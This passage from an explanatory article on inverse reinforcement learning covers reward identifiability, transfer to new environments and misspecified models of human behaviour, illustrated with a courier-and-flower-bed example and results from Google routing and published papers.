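| Maximum entropy, one parameter per road segment | 49.2% | 54.0% |
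| Maximum entropy, neural network plus one parameter per segment | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, same reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hand-tuned penalties covered things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For two-wheelers, they did slightly worse than no penalties at all. Worldwide, the learned reward raised accuracy for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. However, the researchers initialised every learned reward from the hand-tuned one.

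RHIP, the researchers' algorithm, connects the two models of an imperfect expert. It assumes that people choose randomly, as in the maximum entropy model, for the first H steps and then follow the best route. Setting H to 1 gives the Boltzmann-rational model, and letting H grow without limit gives maximum entropy. RHIP was most accurate with H set to 10, where it also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may weigh all routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it. The results are weak evidence about how people think, because accuracy improved on the next-best IRL methods by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and the paper used a lenient threshold for statistical significance of p < 0.122.

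Changing the form of the reward from a weighted sum of features to one parameter per road segment had a much larger effect, adding four to five percentage points.

### A good fit is not proof of the right reward

Some of those road-segment parameters clearly don't represent drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a popular road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed, and the hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned reward corrected this with a large bonus for driving through the gate. The bonus improves the routes, but it compensates for a map error rather than reflecting a preference for the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their policy will inadvertently learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

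The taxi study's reward doesn't represent any one driver either, since the researchers pooled data from all 25 drivers. In their survey of 21 students, none of seven routes between two familiar places ever got more than eight votes, and 15 students changed their choice with the time of day or the weather.

In simulations, good behaviour can be even weaker evidence. Gleave and Toyer describe Hopper, a standard test in which a one-legged robot must hop forward and the attempt ends if it falls. An agent given the same positive reward at every step during an attempt learns seemingly competent behaviour, because it must stay upright to keep collecting reward. Some IRL programs can only produce positive rewards during an attempt, so they may appear to solve the task whatever they have learned from the expert.

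A more demanding test is to use the reward somewhere new, as Fu and colleagues did in simulation. Google's researchers provide a partial test on real roads. They trained a separate reward for each region of the world, and each reward predicted routes less well outside its own region. They attribute this to local preferences, but the drop may also reflect how much of each reward describes the local map, since corrections like the one for the gate in Nottingham don't help in another city.

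## How much of the reward can perfect demonstrations reveal?

More demonstrations make an estimate of the reward more precise. But even an observer who watched the expert forever and knew exactly how the expert makes choices could not learn everything about the reward. Cao and colleagues isolate this problem by splitting IRL into two tasks. The first is to estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. These frequencies approach the true probabilities as the number of observations grows, as long as the expert keeps returning to every state. The second is to infer the reward from the policy, and even unlimited data doesn't make that easier.

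### The feasible reward set

One can treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward and returns the policy of an expert who has that reward. For an observed policy π, the feasible reward set contains every reward that would have produced π:

feasible reward set = {R : f(R) = π}

The reward is partially identifiable if more than one reward function fits the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues note that this is often true even with infinite data. Ng and Russell's inequality describes the set of rewards that fit when the expert always takes an optimal action. If a delivery is worth 10, every flower penalty of at least 0.9 fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to experts who fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. Each expert adds one linear constraint.

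The set of rewards that fit the expert's policy depends on the behavioural model, not on the algorithm. Skalse and Abate prove that anything an algorithm computes from the policy leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the policy does. A better algorithm may return a different reward from the set, but it can't identify which one is the expert's.

### What noisy choices determine

Consider an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model with a temperature of 1. The log probability of an action is then Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

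R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

V is the only term on the right that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take its place. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and an expert with that reward would follow π and have v as its value function.

The table applies the formula to the courier who can't turn back and walks 98.4% of the time, using three choices of v.

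| Step | v = 0 everywhere | v = the true values | True values, except v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −4.12 | −5 | 4 |
| B to G | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A to C | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| C to D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D to G | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| staying at G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking is worth 4.1 more than cutting under all three rewards, so the courier would behave the same way under each, but the rewards suggest very different motives. In the last column, the courier gets a reward of 4 for trampling the flowers and nothing for delivering the parcel from there. A reader of that column would conclude that the courier enjoys trampling flowers and walks only because the path gives a higher reward.

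Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, a reward R(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknown, one for each state. The courier's garden has six possible steps and five states, so the demonstrations fix a single number, the 4.1. The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the observer sees only the combined effect.

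Skalse and Abate obtain a larger feasible set because their rewards also depend on the next state. They prove that maximum causal entropy behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. On a grid of 25 squares with four actions, such a reward has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 entries. The policy still fixes only 75 independent combinations of them. Shaping accounts for 25 of the remaining dimensions and redistribution for the other 2,400, many of which concern jumps between distant squares that never happen.

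The same theorem holds for Boltzmann-rational experts with a known β. Their choices show how far each action's value falls below that of the best action in that state, but not the best action's value itself.

Kang traces the result to economics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved a version for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity remains even when the world is not divided into a finite number of squares.

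### Why perfect choices reveal less

An expert who never errs shows which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions in every state. If a delivery is worth 10, penalties of 1, 5 and 20 all produce a courier who always walks. A Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 would walk 52% of the time under the first, 98.4% under the second and almost always under the third. The frequency of its mistakes reveals the size of the penalty, because larger penalties make mistakes rarer.

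This advantage can be very small in practice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures what a demonstration reveals by how strongly the expert's policy responds to a change in the reward. For the flower penalty, this measure is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of cutting. It is 0.25 when the two routes tie, 0.016 at a penalty of 5, and about 5 billionths at a penalty of 20. At a penalty of 20, the courier cuts about once in 200 million trips, so an observer who sees a realistic number of trips could conclude only that the penalty is large.

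The measure also distinguishes what is hard to learn from what is impossible to learn. It is exactly zero for a change that doesn't affect the courier's behaviour, such as raising the delivery reward by 1 and the flower penalty by 0.09.

All the extra information from noisy choices depends on the assumed link between how much reward a mistake loses and how often it happens. If the courier's lapses have some other cause, the observer will still calculate a precise but wrong penalty from them.

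The theorem about optimal behaviour holds only if the expert shows every optimal action, for instance by choosing at random when two actions tie. An expert who was indifferent between the routes would then sometimes cut, so a courier who never cuts must strictly prefer walking. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Without the condition, the zero reward stays in the feasible set, and an agent trained on it might do anything, including cut. Skalse and Abate prove that if experts may show only some of the optimal actions, their behaviour no longer determines even which policies are optimal.

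### Where the expert never goes

The theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state. Demonstrations show the policy only in the states the expert visits, so they don't show what a perfect courier would do in the flower bed, which it never enters.

Suppose the courier could also stand still in the flower bed, for no reward. One feasible reward matches the intended one except that it gives −100 for stepping from B to G. Walking is still the best choice at A, so this reward fits the demonstrations. But an agent that started in the bed with this reward would stand there forever, while one with the intended reward would deliver the parcel and earn 10. The observer learns only that nothing in the bed is good enough to make going there worthwhile.

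A noisy courier would provide the missing evidence, since it takes the shortcut about once in 61 trips and then has to choose between standing still and going on. That is why Cao and colleagues can rely on frequencies. An expert who takes every action with nonzero probability eventually visits every state, provided that every state can be reached from every other. The courier's garden doesn't meet this condition because no route leads back from G, so the observer needs many separate deliveries rather than one endless recording.

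Demonstrations can't reveal the reward in states the expert can't reach. Villin and colleagues list changes to the reward in these states, along with potential shaping, among the things that remain unknown however many demonstrations the observer collects. An engineer can fill in the missing rewards with a general rule, such as giving every delivery the same reward wherever the courier comes from. This rule would exclude the −100, but it comes from the engineer rather than the expert.

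### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and Abate say a use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity if every feasible reward would give the same result. Training an agent in the expert's own environment meets this condition. For either kind of noisy expert, all feasible rewards rank all policies in that environment identically. For an optimal expert who shows every optimal action, the same policies are best under every feasible reward, though the ranking of the other policies may differ. A fully trained courier would walk whichever reward in the table above it was trained on, including the one that gives 4 for trampling.

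This guarantee adds little for an engineer who wants the same behaviour in the same environment, because with unlimited data the observer already knows what the expert does in every state and could copy it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting a policy to the recorded actions is equivalent to a form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies' action probabilities. The first column of the table is such a reward, so it contains no information that a copy of the courier's policy would lack.

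Learning a reward can still work better than copying when the expert is noisy. Suppose the path forks at C into two equally long branches and the flower penalty is only 0.5. Cutting is then worth 8.5 and walking 8.1, but a maximum causal entropy courier walks 56% of the time because the fork gives it an extra choice. An agent that copies the courier's most common action would walk, while one trained on any feasible reward, without an entropy bonus, would cut.

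### A longer way round

The main argument for learning a reward is that it should still work when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that a pattern fitted to past behaviour may fail as soon as a government changes its policy, because people's decision rules depend on the conditions they face.

Suppose roadworks lengthen the courier's path from three steps to eight. Walking is now worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. Cutting is still worth 9 − c, so walking is right only if c is at least 4.22. Penalties of 1 and 5 both explained a perfect courier's original demonstrations, but now the courier should cut if the penalty is 1 and walk if it is 5.

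| Steps on the path | Value of walking | Smallest penalty that justifies walking | Best route if c = 1 | Best route if c = 5 | Best route if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.10 | 0.90 | Walk | Walk | Walk |
| 5 | 6.56 | 2.44 | Cut | Walk | Walk |
| 8 | 4.78 | 4.22 | Cut | Walk | Walk |
| 10 | 3.87 | 5.13 | Cut | Cut | Walk |
| 30 | 0.47 | 8.53 | Cut | Cut | Walk |

If the intended penalty is 5 and the learned one is 1, the agent cuts on the eight-step route and has a regret of 0.78. If the learned penalty is 20 instead, the agent does well until the path has ten steps, and on a 30-step path it has a regret of 3.53. If the expert cares more about the flowers, so that the intended penalty is 50, and the learned one is 1, the regret from cutting on the eight-step route rises to 45.8. The original demonstrations would have looked the same in every case.

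A noisy expert doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the observer knows that a delivery is worth 10, the expert's 98.4% rate of walking fixes the penalty at 5, and the agent chooses correctly on any path. If the observer doesn't know the delivery's value, a delivery worth 20 with a penalty of 5.9 fits that rate equally well. On the eight-step route, this reward makes cutting worth 12.1 and walking 9.57, so the agent cuts when it should walk.

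This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping is safe in every environment, because the reward with 20 and 5.9 differs from the intended one only by potential shaping in the old garden but not in the new one. For that to hold in the new garden too, with a potential of 0 on the new squares, the reward would have to include 9 for stepping onto the new stretch of path from C and −9 for returning to D. Walking would then be worth 12.88, which again beats cutting by 0.78. But nobody had ever taken the new steps, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about their rewards, and the engineer gives them 0, like other ordinary steps.

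### Small changes can have large effects

Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the three standard behavioural models, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be even nearly right in a similar one. If the new transition function differs from the old one in any state, by any amount, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards that are as far apart as possible in the new environment on their STARC scale.

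They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. In a version of their example, one reward gives 1 for each of these three steps and −1 for each of the three leftward ones. The other gives 5 for up-right, −1 for right and −1 for down-right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. But once the floor is dry, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

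A much smaller change than the dry floor can also be enough. Suppose again that cutting damages the flowers with probability 0.2, so the intended penalty of 5 lowers the reward by 1 on average. A reward that gives 799 for damaging the flowers and −201 for leaving them intact also averages −1. If the probability of damage rises to 0.21, its average rises to 9. Cutting is then worth 18 under this reward, compared with 7.95 under the intended one.

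Rewards that differ by potential shaping can lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. If we add 90 to the intended reward for stepping from A to C and subtract 100 for stepping from C to D, the two changes cancel at γ = 0.9, so the courier behaves the same. At γ = 0.95, the 100 counts as 95, so walking loses 5. Under the intended reward, walking would be ahead by only 4.5 at this discount factor, so the loss makes cutting the better route. This could happen if an engineer trains an agent to be more patient than the expert was.

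These theorems describe the worst case, and the rewards that produce it are often absurd, such as giving a courier 799 for trampling flowers. If no reward can exceed 10 in size, raising the probability of damage from 0.2 to 0.21 can change the value of cutting by at most 0.14. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might do well if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards. But the penalties of 1 and 5 are equally simple, and a longer path was enough to make the optimal behavior under them differ.

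### When can a learned reward transfer?

The claim that rewards transfer better than policies is true of the expert's own reward, but not of every reward in the feasible set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what an observer must know for the claim to hold when experts follow an entropy-regularised policy or a similar one. The observer must know the reward up to a constant for it to transfer exactly to every environment in a range where all the transition probabilities can vary at least a little. Without further assumptions, observing one expert in one environment is not enough, because it leaves a whole function of the state unknown.

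In one example, the world has two states, and the expert earns 1 in one and 0 in the other, but its actions don't affect which state comes next. The expert acts at random, and the negative of its reward explains this behavior as well as the true reward does. In another environment, where actions do affect the next state, an agent trained on the negative reward would seek out the state that the expert wants to avoid.

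Weaker guarantees hold for small changes in the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the possible rewards are bounded and the new environment is similar enough to the original, a policy trained on a reward learned from a single expert does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged, and they measure similarity by the angles between these two sets.

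The noisy courier shows why both assumptions help. Its demonstrations show that c − 0.09g = 4.1, where g is the reward for a delivery. On a four-step path, walking is right if c − 0.171g, which equals 4.1 − 0.081g, is positive. An engineer who knows only that g is less than 50 can be sure that it is. On the eight-step path, the quantity is 4.1 − 0.332g, so the engineer has to know that g is less than 12.4. The more the new decision differs from the one the expert faced, the more the engineer has to know from other sources.

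Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, one expert can be enough to recover it up to a constant. They clarify Fu and colleagues' condition for AIRL, which requires all states to be linked, and extend it to environments with random transitions. In those environments, the agent also needs enough different actions to influence where it ends up. The state-only assumption can be partly tested. The reward must satisfy an equation for every state and action but has only one unknown per state, so an observed policy may not fit any state-only reward.

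Economists usually supply the missing information themselves. Kang explains that knowing the reward of one action in every state is enough to work out all the others. In Rust's study of bus engines, for example, that action is replacing the engine, and the model takes its cost as given. For the courier, the engineer would have to supply five rewards: one for walking at A and one for the only possible step from each of the other four states. The demonstrations would then determine the sixth, the flower penalty. If the engineer correctly says that a delivery is worth 10, the inferred penalty is 5 and the reward works for a path of any length. If the engineer sets all five to 0 for convenience, the inferred penalty is 4.1 and the agent will never cut, even when the path has 30 steps.

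The guarantee in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also depends on such choices. Experts act in a controlled setting, such as a test track, and agents must then act somewhere else, such as a city street. The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy may all change. The guarantee limits the regret in the new environment, but it requires fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy and having data that cover the relevant situations. One of the paper's methods solves the equations for both environments together, which makes the agent less sensitive to errors from the first environment. This reduces the effect of limited data, but the agent will still reliably pursue the wrong reward if the averages are wrong.

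Demonstrations from more than one environment can replace some of these assumptions. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward shrinks towards zero in every environment in a chosen set as an expert provides more demonstrations across that set. Some loss may remain in other environments, because decisions there can depend on parts of the reward that never affected the expert's choices.

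## What happens when the expert does not behave as the method assumes?

Suppose the expert courier has never noticed the path. It cares about the flowers as much as the author does, with a penalty of c = 5, but it cuts through the bed because it knows no other way to G. An observer who assumes that the courier knows the garden and acts optimally must conclude that cutting through is at least as good as taking the path. The observer therefore infers that 9 − c ≥ 8.1, or a penalty of at most 0.9. An agent trained with any penalty below 0.9 will also cut through the bed, with a regret of 4.1, even though its own map shows the path.

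Allowing for random mistakes does not help. The Bayesian observer started by considering penalties of 0, 2, 5 and 20 equally plausible and assumed a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1. After ten cuts, this observer is 99.997% sure that the penalty is 0, and further trips only increase that confidence. The model assumes that mistakes are independent, but this courier makes the same mistake for the same reason every time.

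Misspecification is a mismatch between the behavioural model and the expert's actual behaviour. The feasible reward set always contains the expert's reward if the model is correct, but may not if the model is misspecified.

### Why an expert might take the worse route

The expert may hold false beliefs. If the courier thinks a crossing damages the flowers only one time in ten, when it always does, cutting seems worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which beats walking. The courier's choices depend on the penalty multiplied by the risk it believes in, so an observer who assumes the courier knows the real risk will infer a penalty ten times too small. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A method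 that assumes near-optimal behaviour might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines.

An expert can also know all the facts and still plan badly. A courier that looks only two steps ahead sees the delivery at the end of the shortcut, but not the one at the end of the three-step path. It therefore values the path at 0 and the shortcut at 9 − c, so it takes the shortcut whenever the penalty c is below 9.

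Sometimes the observer is wrong about which options the expert had. If the path was closed during the recorded trips, the courier could not have taken it, but an observer with an old map will read each trip as a decision against walking. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors, which can be catastrophic, in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

| Why the courier cuts | What a cut shows about the penalty |
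|---|---|
| It compares the two routes correctly | At most 0.9 |
| It thinks a crossing does damage one time in ten | At most 9 |
| It plans only two steps ahead | At most 9 |
| It doesn't know the path, or the path is closed | Nothing |

Preferences that change with time are harder to fit into such a table. Shah and colleagues mention the familiar finding that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but that some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Exponential discounting, the kind that γ describes, cannot produce this reversal, but hyperbolic discounting can. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

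Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work through an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

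What the person does depends on how well they foresee this. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" person expects to give up and never buys it. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can explain the naïve person only by supposing that the membership costs nothing, since paying and then going home brings no other benefit.

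### Can the observer infer the mistakes too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's reward and their mistakes without assuming something about how people err. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if applying p to R gives the observed policy.

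Any reward can be consistent with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Even if a courier walks every time, several combinations of reward and planner fit that behavior perfectly.

| Reward | Planner | Why the courier walks |
|---|---|---|
| −5 for trampling, 10 for delivering | Picks the highest value | 8.1 is more than 4 |
| 5 for trampling, −10 for delivering | Picks the lowest value | −8.1 is less than −4 |
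| 0 everywhere | Ignores the reward | It always walks |
| 1 for each action the courier in fact takes, 0 for others | Picks the largest immediate reward | 1 is more than 0 |

This differs from the ambiguity that remains under a correct model, which demonstrations in other environments can reduce. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that when the reward is unknown, any policy an agent chooses has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward.

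Armstrong and Mindermann show why it does not help here to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a program produces a planner and a reward that fit the policy, adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, makes it a program for the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra symbols also turn a program for the policy into one that produces a reward of 0 and a planner that always returns that policy. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Similar constructions give the last row of the table and its negative.

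Reversing a reward is just as simple, because one minus sign on the reward and another in the planner leave the behaviour unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the courier's reward and its exact opposite about equal weight. If an observer thought them equally likely, the average reward would be 0 on every step, and every policy would look equally good.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which the reversed pair is not absurd. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls. She may want to win the money and think her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two motives are opposites here, but both lead her to call.

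### How much does the argument rule out?

One premise concerns the programming language, because program length depends on it and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, since designing a language that favors the correct pair would require already knowing that pair. They also find that complexity measures that include running time do not remove the problem.

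Another part of the argument, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones, is only an informal conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that human biases are full of arbitrary detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, about what is rational. The conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, because if the accepted explanation were as simple as the empty ones, it would only tie with them, and it would still tie with its negative.

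The conclusion depends on simplicity being the observer's only guide. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and write that their result is "no reason for despair".

Some of these assumptions can be modest. The observer can rule out the second row of the table by assuming that the courier does better than the worst it could do by its own reward, and the third by assuming that its actions depend on what it wants. The last row is harder to rule out because a courier with that reward acts perfectly, but the observer can do so by assuming that only flowers and deliveries can matter.

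In Alice's case, an observer could wait for a game in which she knows Bob's cards, but must then assume that she wants the same thing in both games. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks.

Modest assumptions are more useful for ruling out absurd explanations than for choosing between sensible ones. In the opening example, the courier with a penalty of 5 loses about half of the available value by cutting through the flowers, while a courier who doesn't care about flowers loses nothing. Assuming that experts are close to optimal therefore favours the wrong explanation, that the courier doesn't care. The observer needs more specific information, such as whether the courier has ever seen the path.

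### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate study which errors in the assumed model of the expert's behaviour are harmless. They suppose that one behavioural model produces the data while the method assumes another. The method finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the model it assumes. They call the method robust to the error if every reward it could return is equivalent to the expert's. Equivalent rewards can be ones that have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ones that rank all policies in the same order.

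| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

If the engineer only needs the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model therefore works with any pattern of expert mistakes, as long as the best action in each state remains the most common one. The courier who has never noticed the path does not meet this condition.

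A wrong β is harmless by itself because it multiplies all the differences between action values by the same number. If the courier has β = 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred differences are twice as large, but the order of policies in that garden stays the same. Adding a reward from another source can change that order. An engineer who knows that a delivery is worth 10 and assumes β = 0.5 will infer a penalty of 9.1, and when the path is 30 steps long, the agent will follow it when it should cut across the garden.

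None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even by the weaker standard. For the courier, the damage from a wrong discount factor is slight. In general, the log odds of walking are

β(c − γ(1 − γ)g)

When g = 10, β = 1 and the true penalty is 5, an observer who sees the same 98.4% but assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9 infers a penalty of c = 4.1 + 0.099 ≈ 4.20.

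The error is small because the two routes reach G only one step apart. Suppose instead that the courier could spend one step laying stones, which would then earn a reward of 1 on every later step. At γ = 0.9, those future rewards are worth 9, so if the courier is indifferent between laying the stones and not, the work itself must have a reward of −9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would value the same future rewards at 99 and infer a reward of −99 for the work.

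A wrong transition function causes errors like those from false beliefs. Suppose a crossing always damages the flowers, but the observer thinks it does so only one time in five. The observer would then infer a penalty of 25 from the rate of 98.4%. This mistake doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the agent plans with the same wrong risk, because the expected penalty is still 0.2 × 25 = 5. If someone corrects the risk but keeps the reward, the expected penalty rises to 25.

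Assuming a nearly correct discount factor or transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct order of policies. Skalse and Abate at first presumed that it would, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves otherwise. Under a STARC metric, which compares how two reward functions order policies, the inferred reward can be about half the maximum distance from the expert's, however close the assumed discount factor or transition function is to the true one.

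The proof relies on rewards like the one in the previous section, whose extra 90 and −100 cancel at only one discount factor. With larger numbers, even a tiny error in the discount factor can change the best route. Few engineers would accept such a reward for a courier. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem. For example, if only one step in the environment earns anything, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. But the restriction must not exclude the expert's real reward.

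### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Another theorem in the same paper applies to any small error in the observed policy. If a behavioural model makes the policy change continuously with the reward, a nearly correct policy cannot guarantee even a roughly correct reward. A courier with one thousandth of the intended reward walks 50.1% of the time, and one with the negative of that scaled-down reward walks 49.9%. An observer whose figures are off by a quarter of a percentage point could mistake one courier for the other, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

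This is less alarming than it sounds, because a courier who chooses almost at random gets almost the same reward whatever it chooses. STARC distances ignore the size of a reward, so this mistake gets the largest possible distance. The theorem still holds if all rewards must have the same overall size, but then the size can come from potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too show that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so that improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. They check their analysis on control tasks with simulated and human data.

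Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely available. Many of the results also assume "strong log-concavity", which roughly means that the likelihood of the data falls steeply on all sides of the best reward. Hong and Bhatia do not settle whether this is usually true.

The courier example shows how both sides can be right. If the observer knows that a delivery is worth 10, one penalty fits the data best, and a small error has a limited effect. Misjudging the 98.4% by one percentage point in either direction keeps the penalty between 4.5 and 6.0.

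But the effect grows as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a courier with a penalty of 20 for crossing the flower bed daydreams on one trip in a hundred and walks through it. From this behavior, the Boltzmann-rational model infers a penalty of only 5.5. It would infer the same penalty for a courier with the same habit and a true penalty of 50. Because the model assumes that costly mistakes are extremely rare, a few lapses unrelated to cost can make it greatly underestimate the penalty.

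### Knowing how someone discounts is not enough

The results so far concern observers with the wrong model of the expert. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate instead consider an observer who knows exactly how the expert discounts and wants to find the policy that would be best under exponential discounting. They extend the Boltzmann-rational model to resolute, naïve and sophisticated experts, and prove that in all three cases the expert's behaviour generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to find that policy.

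The result applies in nearly every environment where all tasks end after a limited number of steps, provided only that the expert's weight on the next step, relative to the present one, differs from γ. For any true reward, some other reward then produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

A courier who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to its first three steps. Under the intended reward, cutting is worth −5 + 10/2 = 0 and walking is worth 10/3 = 3.33. If the reward for entering the flower bed changes to −15 and the reward for going on from there to G changes to 30, cutting is still worth −15 + 30/2 = 0, so the courier still walks. At γ = 0.9, however, cutting is worth −15 + 27 = 12 under the new reward, while walking is worth 8.1.

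An engineer could exclude this reward by requiring, as before, that a delivery be worth the same from either side. Walking would then be the best route for any positive delivery value.

Even if all the rewards in the gym example were known exactly, it could still be unclear whether an assistant should help the person exercise, as they wished at the start, or let them go home, as they wish now. Skalse and Abate note that with time-inconsistent preferences, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another. Choosing exponential discounting as the standard means deciding which of the person's wishes should count.

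### Mistakes can be informative

A person's mistakes can make their reward easier to infer, if the observer models those mistakes correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) expressed biases as changes to the Bellman equation. For instance, changing the transition probabilities gives an optimist, and limiting the number of steps gives a short-sighted planner. They simulated each kind of person in small random environments with 64 possible rewards and measured how much probability an observer with the correct model gave to the true reward. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, some setting made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

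For example, a perfect courier walks whether the penalty is 5 or 20, so we can't tell from its route which penalty applies. The short-sighted courier, which plans two steps ahead, cuts if the penalty is 5 and walks if it is 20.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation where a car had to merge into traffic. They used four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.39, where a lower loss means the observer gives the true reward more probability. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.38, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when it valued speed enough, and watching that driver reduced the loss to 0.69.

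The benefit can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards could be worse than the observer's guess before seeing any behaviour. But the model did not need to be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still inferred rewards much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

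In each of these simulations, the researchers knew which bias they had put in. Chan and colleagues point out that real people combine several biases, some not yet identified, and that researchers can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward.

### Learning how people err

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network to represent it. They tested this on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven reward squares, and twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and two discounted hyperbolically, one naïve about its discounting and the other sophisticated. The other six were the same but also made random mistakes. The researchers trained an agent on each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the agent obtained.

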